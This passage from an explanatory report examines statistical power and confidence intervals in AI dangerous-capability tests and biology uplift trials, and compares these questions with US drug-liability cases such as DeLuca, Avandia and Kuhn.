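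| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 0% to 28% | 11% to 61% |
| Exact | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide. But if the results are independent, its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, which is an advantage for a negative finding about a dangerous capability. The choice of interval hardly matters in a dispute over ten failures, because all three alternatives include a rate of 25%.

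Some statisticians would rather report no interval than a doubtful one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so a developer with ten tasks could not use it to get error bars.

In simulations where questions came in groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave confidence intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups was accurate at every sample size.

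AISI researchers have released a tool for building hierarchical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable even for tests with fewer than 20 data points. In a hierarchical model, each task has its own success rate, but the model assumes that these rates come from a common distribution, so the results on one task influence the estimates for the others. The output can include the probability that the true rate is above a threshold. Near the threshold, this probability is more useful than a score alone because, as Luettgau and colleagues point out, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% hardly differ even if the threshold is 25%.

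Sharing information between tasks has a drawback for safety work. Suppose an AI model succeeds three times in ten on one task and never on nine others. A hierarchical statistical model will usually put its success rate on the first task below 30%, because part of the result was probably luck. That is a sensible way to estimate ten rates at once, but a developer shouldn't use it to dismiss the successes on the first task. If the AI model fails every attempt on every task, the estimates depend heavily on the tester's prior assumptions about how success rates vary.

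Keller and colleagues tested a related method, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. With the right assumptions, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. Testers can also use it to decide whether to add tasks or attempts. The AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about small tables of data and the other about the validity of logical arguments. Results varied more between questions in the table set, and more between attempts at the same question in the logic set. A tester with money for a few more runs should therefore write new table questions but could usefully repeat the logic questions.

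*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of existing research, concludes that these methods already exist but that evaluators have adopted them unevenly. A developer that used no interval would struggle to explain why, though it could still argue about which one to use.

### When the hard tasks run out

A large set of tasks can still contain too few of the ones that matter. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

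Five long tasks are too few to distinguish well between very capable models. A model that can do half of all tasks this long has about a 19% chance of solving at least four of the five, and one that can do 80% of them has about a 26% chance of solving three or fewer. Repeating the other 223 tasks would barely help. New long tasks are slow to make, because a person needs two full working days just to complete a 16-hour task once.

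Whether the shortage of tasks matters depends on the threshold. If a developer had set its threshold at eight hours on tasks like these, the whole interval would lie above it, and the test would be enough to show that the model had crossed it. A threshold of 40 hours would fall inside the interval, so the test would be inconclusive. A threshold of 100 hours lies above the interval, so a developer might report that the model had not reached it, but that finding would rely on extending a curve well past the lengths at which METR has enough tasks to check it.

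A test can also be too easy to distinguish a new model from an old one. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, discuss OpenAI's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a slightly different set of questions in a harder format, where they had to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. If so, repeating the same questions would only have made OpenAI more confident that the two models were equal.

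### What developers disclose

To check any of this, an outsider needs to know how many tasks there were, how many times the developer ran them, and how uncertain the score was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that includes all three, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its 28 criteria for reporting question-based tests of chemical and biological capabilities also cover which results would rule a capability in or out, and what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

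STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer can score well by fully describing a very small test. Its checklist has no item for statistical power or for the number of clusters, which Miller recommends publishing alongside the number of questions. But a developer that followed STREAM would publish most of the figures a critic needs for a rough power calculation.

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on STREAM, used the standard to grade three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. At least one report fully met each of eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No report met the other seven. Most individual tests scored much lower. Counting criteria that were at least partly met, the Gemini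 report met at most five of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Claude report met at most 11 of 23. The OpenAI report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

For the virology test, Google's report was the only one to include labelled confidence intervals, but also the only one to leave out how human experts had scored. Readers of the other two reports could compare the model's score with the experts' but couldn't tell how far off the model's score might be.

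Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell what kinds of subtask the set contained, so nobody outside could judge how many of the questions were independent. Even if all 33 were, the set would be too small to reliably detect small differences between models. Suppose each model's success rate varies from question to question, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. By Miller's formula, a comparison with one attempt at each question has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 31 percentage points or more. With unlimited attempts at each question, that minimum would fall to about 14 points.

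Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports and one type of risk, and reporting may have improved since. Their overall impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. In the United States, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft official guidance on evaluating language models. Companies can choose whether to adopt the guidance, but California requires large developers to describe their approach to national standards, so a finished version could become part of the frameworks that those developers must follow.

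None of the three reports specified concretely what results would have led the developer to a different conclusion, which is the most serious omission for a power argument. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, and OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither explained how the results would have combined to change the overall verdict. Without that decision rule, an outsider can put a confidence interval around each score but can't calculate the chance that the assessment as a whole would have detected a dangerous model.

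## Trials with human participants

Adding a thousand people to an uplift trial is harder than adding a thousand attempts to an automated test, which a developer can do by paying for more computing. Developers still run these trials because a model's own score doesn't show how much a novice could do with its help.

The developer randomly assigns participants to a control group with only internet access or to a group that also has the model. Graders then score the results without knowing each participant's group. The uplift is the difference between the groups, which researchers express in percentage points or as a ratio.

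### Why small trials miss a doubling

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone, and the model would double that to 10%. With 77 people in each group, the developer should expect about four successes in the control group and eight in the other. The standard error of the difference is

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 77] ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 percentage points. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is 8.3 points. The true difference is only five points, so the trial detects it only if luck adds another three. That happens about 22% of the time.

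To get 80% power, the developer needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 0.84 comes from the choice of 80% power. The same formula shows how much depends on the control group's success rate.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Power with 77 people a group | People a group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
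| 20% | 40% | 79% | about 80 |
| 10% | 20% | 42% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 22% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | under 10% | about 2,300 |

A trial also needs more participants because it has to estimate two rates. If the developer already knew that exactly 5% of novices succeed without the model, a single group of about 185 people would be enough, instead of 860 people in two groups. Each participant provides only one result, however many prompts they send.

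Large effects are much easier to detect. A trial with 77 people in each group has about a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%. That meets the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend if a fivefold improvement is the smallest that matters, but the same trial can be a poor test for a doubling.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what the researchers describe as the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus. The researchers gave 76 of them access to the internet only, and the other 77 access to the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,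 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. They calculated that with about 75 people per group, a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, would have 90% power to detect that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, which would still have given the trial roughly 75% power. But the tasks were much harder than anyone expected, and the researchers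 themselves call the trial underpowered. They estimate that at the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

The mistake was to assume the wrong success rates, which is easier to forgive than never doing a power calculation. But a developer that assumed today that 19% of novices would succeed unaided in a similar trial would have to explain why it had ignored this result.

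The confidence intervals are a better guide than the power figure to what the trial established. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the control group to 6.9 points in favor of the models. This comfortably excludes the 21.6-point improvement that the researchers had planned to detect. But the ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the planned improvement expressed as a ratio (about 2.1). The trial therefore can't rule out that the models doubled a novice's chance of success.

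Whether this gap is large depends on what a developer is worried about. Seven extra successes for every hundred novices who try would be a small effect in a study of teaching methods, but an enormous one if each success were a working weapon.

The researchers later fitted a Bayesian model that combined results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. The upper end matches that of the earlier ratio by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated probability that the AI models helped with the core tasks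 was about 78%, although the raw results slightly favored participants without access.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the benefit was probably modest and that effects above about 2.6 times are unlikely. That is a fair reading for these participants and models. But the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it estimates the effect on a typical task rather than on the whole project.

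More participants wouldn't have removed the trial's other limits. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI models, and about 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more skilled users might have got more help. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and split the project into separate tasks, so real novices would face obstacles that the participants didn't. The models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do.

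Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. This tends to shrink the difference between the groups, which is cautious when a researcher wants to prove that a treatment works but favors the developer in a safety trial. Here it had little effect, because the ratio was 0.80 among the 128 people who attended regularly. On one core task, though, the models' advantage was statistically significant only among regular attenders, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without.

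### Two studies from January 2024

The first well-known uplift studies tested written plans and answers instead of laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, had 12 teams of three people play attackers and write plans over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Experts rated each plan on a nine-point scale. The teams with models scored 0.22 points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

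Mouton and colleagues published the teams' scores but no confidence interval for the difference between teams with and without a model. Calculated from those scores, the interval runs from about 1.2 points lower with a model to 0.8 points higher. The comparison had 80% power to detect only improvements of about 1.4 points or more, on a scale where all 12 plans scored between 2 and just over 5. The comparison is therefore too imprecise to show that the models gave no useful help.

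The researchers concluded more broadly that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could then help with. They had some separate evidence for this, because no team produced a plan that the experts rated as satisfactory. That included all 11 teams with a model, three of which were extra teams with unusual mixes of expertise. If those 11 teams were a random sample of attackers, their failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 24%. The researchers acknowledged that differences between teams probably mattered more than access to a model, and said that future work should use more teams.

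OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant, and acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

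The dispute was about how OpenAI tested for significance. The company compared the groups on every measure, for every task, separately for experts and students, and then applied the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. It disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction had hidden an effect. He said the correction protects against researchers who search through many unrelated results and report whichever looks impressive, but OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test. Walsh (2024), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also identifies the use of the correction as the main objection to the study.

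Marcus is right that the correction for multiple comparisons was poorly suited to OpenAI's purpose. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, each result had to reach a significance level of 0.1% instead of 5%. With 25 people in each group, the smallest effect that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting then rises from about 0.7 to about 1.2 standard deviations.

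Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, the group using it would still get at least four of the five successes about 17% of the time. Marcus also notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better by this measure on all five tasks, which he compares to a coin landing the same way five times in a row. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. A group that happened to include a few stronger experts could do better on every task.

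OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and did not claim to have shown that the model was harmless. It also questioned the use of standard significance tests when missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The published results included the effect, although a reader who looked only for the words "statistically significant" would have missed it. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome before the study, there would have been little dispute.

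Besides citing cost, OpenAI said it wanted as few participants as possible because more people learn about biological threats with each trial. A developer with hundreds of volunteers could reasonably raise the same concern, though it applies less to a trial that uses a harmless stand-in for the threat.

### What system cards report

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, and some cards include uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one from an Anthropic card, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another had those resources and a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute lists no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three other developers.

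With ten people per group, a comparison of average scores has 80% power only if the model raises performance by about 1.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant ahead of roughly nine-tenths of the control group. If the outcome were success or failure, the trial would have less than a 1% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%. In about a fifth of such trials, nobody in either group would succeed.

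Small groups can still reveal large effects. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores in a virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the group that used Mythos Preview as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If each group had ten people and a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 0.27 and 0.68 would be about 0.22 to 0.60, so chance would be a poor explanation for it. If scores like these matter, the result is already alarming, and the number of participants alone is not a good reason to dismiss it.

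A clear difference in scores doesn't settle whether the model has crossed a threshold. In the system card that covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and believed that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. If a developer cleared a new model because of such a comparison, the doubt about the old model would also apply to the new one.

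The participants also have to resemble the people the finding is about. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its model o1-preview couldn't meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons, although it helped trained experts with planning more than Google searches did. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that OpenAI's test results didn't clearly establish the claim about novices.

### Learning more from each participant

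Recruiting more people is often unrealistic. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues averaged 37 four-hour sessions each in the laboratory, or more than 22,000 hours in total. A similar trial with 430 people in each group would take about 127,000 hours. A better design can reduce the number of participants needed.

The easiest improvement is to record scores instead of only successes and failures. Suppose participants' performance follows a bell curve and only the top 5% of the control group would succeed. If the model doubles that share by helping everyone equally, it raises the average score by about 0.36 standard deviations. A developer needs about 120 people per group to detect this with 80% power by comparing average scores, instead of the 430 needed when comparing success rates. This reduction depends on everyone benefiting equally. A model that helps only a few strong participants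 succeed could raise the success rate while barely changing the average.

Partial credit for completed steps works in a similar way. In an exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into steps and found that the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Their estimates of the probability that the models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is much more informative than nine people completing the core tasks. But the results for the 22 steps aren't independent, because anyone who fails an early step can't reach the later ones. Getting further also doesn't mean finishing, and the one step where the group with models was behind was completing a task.

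In a paired design, each participant does one task with the model and a comparable task without it. If participants' two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 60 people in total give the same statistical power as two groups of 120 each. The developer has to use different tasks and vary whether participants work with the model first or second, because they can't forget what the model taught them. This is practical for short written exercises but much harder for eight weeks of laboratory work.

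Researchers can also pair groups instead of individuals, which helps with a moderate sample but not with a very small one. Mouton and colleagues gave each of their four scenarios to one team without a model and two teams with one. Comparing teams within each scenario cuts the standard error from 0.46 to 0.37, but the interval gets wider, running from about −1.4 to +1.0, because four pairs are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

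Developers could also pool their trials. Six trials with 77 people per group would together have more than 80% power to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, if they used the same tasks and the models had the same effect. The effect is unlikely to stay the same for long, so an average over several generations of models will probably understate what the newest can do. Pooling only the control groups avoids this problem, because their results don't depend on which model the developer is testing. With a very large pool of past controls, a trial would need roughly 185 new participants instead of 860. The developer would have to show that the past controls had similar skills and worked under the same conditions, and include trials with unwelcome results in the pool.

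None of these methods determines how much uplift is too much. OpenAI asked in 2024 how developers could set such thresholds in advance, and two years later Hong and colleagues still found no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift. A developer can choose a maximum tolerable effect before the trial and promise to report a negative finding only if the whole confidence interval falls below it, much as regulators do with fixed margins in some drug trials. Hong and colleagues' main result would have passed with a maximum of a threefold increase or ten percentage points, but failed with a twofold increase or five percentage points. Anyone who set the maximum after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the model passed.

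The developer can also use the chosen maximum to calculate how large the trial needs to be. Suppose 5% of the control group succeeds, the maximum is an increase of five percentage points, and the model makes no difference. The developer then needs about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below the maximum. If the model adds one percentage point, the developer needs about 510 in each group.

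## Power arguments in lawsuits over whether a product caused harm

American judges have heard arguments about undersized studies for decades, mostly in lawsuits over drugs. A patient sues a manufacturer, the manufacturer cites studies that found no statistically significant increase in risk, and the patient's expert replies that the studies were too small to detect one.

A patient who sues a drug manufacturer has to prove that the drug caused the injury. Arguing that the manufacturer's studies had too little statistical power may stop a jury from treating them as proof of safety, but the patient still needs some evidence of harm. An authority that enforces a duty to test may not need any, so these lawsuits are a better guide to how judges handle the statistics than to who should win a dispute over inadequate testing.

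The studies usually report a relative risk, which is the rate of the injury among people who took the drug divided by the rate among people who didn't. A relative risk of 1 means the two rates are the same, and a relative risk of 2 means the rate was twice as high among people who took the drug.

### Bendectin and the risk of a miss

Amy DeLuca was born with malformed legs. Her family blamed Bendectin, a morning sickness drug her mother had taken while pregnant, and sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. More than 1,000 other families also sued the company. No published study had concluded that Bendectin increased the risk of birth defects. The trial judge excluded the testimony of Alan Done, the family's only expert on causation, and ended the case. In *DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1990), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in an opinion by Judge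 Stapleton.

Done reanalysed mostly the same data that other experts had used to clear the drug. He followed the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who objects to sorting studies into "significant" and "not significant". Several small studies can each fall short of statistical significance even though most of them point towards harm, so a reader who discards them one at a time may miss a real risk. Done put the relative risks and confidence intervals from all the studies on one graph and concluded that most of the data pointed to birth defects.

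Stapleton took the danger of a miss seriously. Statisticians call it a type two error, and its probability is 100% minus the power. To show how large it can be, he cited an analysis from an employment discrimination case in which a 5% risk of a false alarm came with a 50% risk of a miss. That 50% can't be carried over to another study, because the risk of a miss depends on the size of the effect and the number of people studied. Stapleton acknowledged that the relationship between the two errors is not simple, but he gave neither number. Done hadn't given an effect size either, meaning how much he thought Bendectin raised the risk of limb defects.

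Merrell Dow wanted a rule barring experts from testifying that Bendectin causes birth defects unless they had a result significant at the 5% level. Two other appeals courts had already refused to admit such testimony without a new, statistically significant study. Stapleton left the question open and told the trial judge to hear evidence on the rule. He described the underlying issue as "what risk of what type of error the judicial system is willing to tolerate".

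In *DeLuca by DeLuca v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1992), the district court reconsidered Done's testimony but again ruled against the family. The Third Circuit affirmed in a single word in 1993.

### Why lawyers ask about a doubling

Stapleton said that if the family relied on Done's analysis alone, and New Jersey applied the usual standard of "more probable than not", they would eventually have to prove a relative risk above 2.

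The reasoning takes one line of algebra. Suppose the injury occurs at rate b without the drug and at rate RR × b with it. Among people who took the drug and were injured, the share who would have escaped without it is

(RR − 1) / RR

At a relative risk of 2, half of the injuries among users are attributable to the drug. Stapleton gave the example of an expert who could attribute 25% of them to the drug, which corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.33. A jury could hear that testimony as evidence that the drug can cause the injury, but it wouldn't be enough by itself to show that the drug had probably injured this child.

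The burden of proof can therefore supply the alternative hypothesis that a power calculation needs. In *Miller v. Pfizer*, which a federal court in Kansas decided in 2002, a family blamed an antidepressant for a suicide. The judge appointed independent experts, and one, John Concato, calculated that the pooled clinical trials had more than a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk of suicidal behavior. The judge excluded the family's causation expert and ruled for Pfizer, and the appeals court affirmed.

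Concato stated his alternative, so readers could see that the trials were strong evidence against a doubling but might have been nearly useless as evidence against an increase of 10%. His calculation helped the manufacturer. Claimants use power arguments more often, but a calculation with a stated alternative can also show that a study was big enough.

A doubling of risk is a benchmark for compensation, not for safety. A drug that raised the risk of heart attacks by half could harm thousands of people, none of whom could show from that figure alone that the drug probably caused their heart attack. An authority that applied the doubling rule to an uplift trial would be using a compensation standard to judge safety.

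### Two courts that did not ask for an alternative

Patients who sued over the diabetes drug Avandia claimed that it caused heart attacks. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, relied on randomized trials, and the patients' experts replied that the trials were all "underpowered to study cardiac risks". In 2011, a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted this argument and let the experts testify.

Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who writes from the defence side, criticises the ruling on his blog, Tortini, in *Improper Claims That Studies Lack Power, Made Without Specifying An Alternative Hypothesis*. The judge never asked what increase in risk the trials were supposed to be too small to detect. RECORD, one of the larger trials, found a relative risk of heart attack of 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. As Schachtman points out, that interval excludes a doubling of risk but not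 an increase of 20%.

The interval also contains enough information to work out the trial's power. Relative risks behave roughly like a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

ln(1.63 / 0.80) / 3.92 ≈ 0.18

A two-sided test at the 5% level then has about the following power. The last column applies the formula from *DeLuca*.

| True relative risk | Power of the trial | Share of users' heart attacks due to the drug |
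|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8% | 9% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 33% |
| 2 | 97% | 50% |

With the risk of a false alarm held at 5%, the trial's risk of a miss ranges from 3% to 92% depending on the size of the increase in heart attacks, so Stapleton's single figure of 50% meant little. The trial was underpowered to detect a 20% increase but not a doubling. The experts could have made a respectable case for using the smaller increase, because a drug can cause heart attacks without doubling them, but no one could check their claim that the trial was underpowered until they specified an increase.

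In *Kuhn v. Wyeth*, a case about hormone therapy and breast cancer, the claimants' expert had set aside several large studies as underpowered. The trial judge excluded his testimony, but the Eighth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2012. Its opinion includes a correct dictionary definition of power but then restates it as "the probability of observing false negatives", which is backwards. A test with 90% power misses an effect of the specified size 10% of the time, but by the court's version it would miss it 90% of the time.

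Schachtman, who is not a neutral observer, reports that the opinion doesn't disclose what alternative the expert had in mind, and suspects that the expert never gave one. He also accuses the judges of confusing power with the validity of a study. That seems a little harsh, since they expressly distinguished a power analysis from a judgment about which of several studies is most reliable. They were right on that point, because even a very large study can be badly designed.

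Of these four cases, only *Miller* had a precise power calculation, and a court-appointed expert made it. In *Avandia* and *Kuhn*, the adversarial process did not reliably get an alternative hypothesis onto the record, though four cases are too few to conclude much from.

### What judges read about power

American judges have an official guide to these questions, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies jointly published the fourth edition on 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. The manual isn't binding, but courts rely on it, and the Supreme Court has quoted the third edition.

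In their chapter on statistics, Kaye and Stern advise calling a low-powered study "inconclusive rather than negative". They say the sample size needed depends on how much error is tolerable, what is being sampled and how. They give judges no minimum, but suggest that a random sample of fewer than two or three dozen items is rarely sensible. They also warn that very large samples can be harder to manage and more prone to bias.

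The "Reference Guide on Statistics" tells judges that a confidence interval or p-value, if it can be calculated for a small sample, means the same as it does for a large one. (A p-value is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if there were no real effect.) The guide doesn't tell judges to disregard small samples, but it warns that the assumptions behind the calculation are hard to check, that approximations based on the bell curve usually fail, and that the intervals tend to be wide and the power low. Ten attempts at a practice server raise all of these concerns, although if every attempt fails, the formula for that case doesn't use the bell curve.

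Judges have had particular trouble with confidence intervals. Several have written that if researchers repeated a study many times, 95% of the new results would fall inside the original interval. In simulations that Kaye and Stern cite, about 83% did. One judge in an asbestos case thought a match within a 99% interval proved more than a match within a 95% interval, but it proves less because the 99% interval is wider.

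A developer could exploit the same confusion. If its model failed ten straight attempts, it could announce with 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 37% of the time. That sounds more rigorous than 95% confidence in a limit of 26%, but both figures come from the same ten failures. Kaye and Stern tell judges that a statement of confidence means practically nothing without the interval.

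In one of the Bendectin cases, the court wrongly thought that a confidence interval accounts for biased memories. Mothers of children with birth defects may have been more likely than other mothers to remember taking the drug. Interviewing every mother in the country would have eliminated the sampling error but not this bias. Similarly, making more attempts in a dangerous capability test reduces sampling error but does not correct for poor prompts. A judge who understands the Bendectin example should be able to understand this too.

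The manual's chapters don't entirely agree. According to *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals*, another of Schachtman's posts, the new epidemiology chapter defines the confidence interval correctly in its text but incorrectly in its glossary, and an introductory chapter on how science works repeats the mistake about future results. An expert on either side of a dispute over a capability test could probably quote the manual in support.

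The epidemiology chapter addresses power more directly. In the third edition, it advises judges to ask whether a study without a significant result tends to exonerate the product or is merely inconclusive, and suggests using power to decide. *Power in the Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence*, an earlier post by Schachtman, complains that the chapter tells judges to specify an alternative hypothesis but not how to choose one. A power curve shows a study's power against every possible effect size, but this doesn't help a court that doesn't know which effect size to consider. *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) compares the third and fourth editions and finds that much of the chapter carried over.

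### When the developer has named the number

The epidemiologist Greenland (2012) defines power only for a given alternative hypothesis, so it can't be calculated without one. Since a critic can always make a study look weak by choosing a small enough effect, Schachtman would have courts ignore objections that a study has too little power until someone states an effect that matters legally.

This fully answers the experts in *Avandia*, but it is a much weaker answer for a developer whose own framework sets a threshold of 10%. The developer chose that number before the dispute and told the public that it mattered. An authority that calculates the power of ten attempts against a rate of 10% gets about 65%, and it has not picked that rate for convenience. To object that a different alternative would have given a different figure, the developer would have to argue that its own threshold was the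 wrong one.

But the objection applies in full again if the authority uses a different number. It might choose a rate of 1% because attackers can make many attempts, and the same test would have only about 10% power to detect that rate. The authority would then have to defend the 1%, as the patients' experts should have defended their 20%. It may be able to, but it could no longer rely on the framework to justify the number.

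Most thresholds aren't percentages. A framework whose threshold is whether the model can "significantly help" a novice is closer to *Avandia* than to *Miller*. A trial with 77 people in each group can be a good test for a fivefold improvement and a poor one for a doubling, and "significantly" could mean either. The developer's sample-size calculation, if it made one, might show what size of improvement the trial was designed to detect, but not whether the developer should have looked for a smaller one.

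Even a numerical threshold doesn't supply the alternative for a power calculation if the decision rule uses that same threshold, as when a test flags a model for solving more than half its tasks. The authority then has to name a rate above the threshold and explain why the test should have flagged a model with that success rate.

### Power calculated from the result

Researchers who get a nonsignificant result sometimes calculate the power their study would have had if the true effect equaled the one they observed. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) call using power calculations made after an experiment to interpret its results "fundamentally flawed", but accept that power calculations are valuable for planning an experiment.

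The figure adds nothing because it is the p-value in another form. If the observed effect is z standard errors from zero, a two-sided test at the 5% level has power against that effect of about

Φ(z − 1.96)

where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. (The formula leaves out the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.) A result that only just reaches significance has z = 1.96, so its observed power is 50%. Every nonsignificant result has a smaller z and so has observed power below about 50%. An expert who reports that a nonsignificant study had low observed power has reported only that it was nonsignificant. In the RECORD trial, z was about 0.7 and the observed power was about 11%, but the same trial had 97% power against a doubling.

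Treating high observed power as support for a negative finding gets the evidence backwards, because it gives the most credit to the nonsignificant study with the largest z, whose data come closest to showing an effect.

If a model never succeeds during a test, the observed power is 0% whether the test had ten attempts or a million, because the calculation uses the observed success rate of zero as the true rate. An authority that relied on observed power would therefore judge even a very thorough test inadequate.

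Rothman and Greenland, in a textbook with Timothy Lash that Schachtman quotes, prefer confidence intervals for analysing data, because an interval uses the results while a power calculation has to speculate about the effect. They also note that an interval can show that the data contain too little information to be reassuring, so their preference is not a defence of small studies. After ten failures, for example, the upper limit of 26% shows, without a power calculation, that the data don't rule out a success rate at the 10% threshold.

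An authority could often drop the power argument and rely on the confidence interval. It would still want the power calculation if the law required a competent test and the complaint was about the test's design. The developer decides how many attempts to make before it has any results, so no interval exists at that point. An expert who calculates the plan's power two years later, against the threshold the developer had already published, is doing a calculation that could have been done at the planning stage. Hoenig and Heisey's objection to observed power doesn't apply, because the calculation uses nothing from the test's result.

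The expert does have to avoid hindsight. If the expert recalculates the power of the trial by Hong and colleagues using the success rate they found, the result shows how little the trial could detect, but not that their plan was careless.

A developer can't rely on high power alone to show that its testing was adequate. Greenland complains that internal reports, especially those written for litigation, use power calculated after the fact to support claims that a study was adequate when it had too few people to reach any conclusion. He also argues that a nonsignificant result from a study with high power doesn't necessarily favor the null hypothesis over the alternative.

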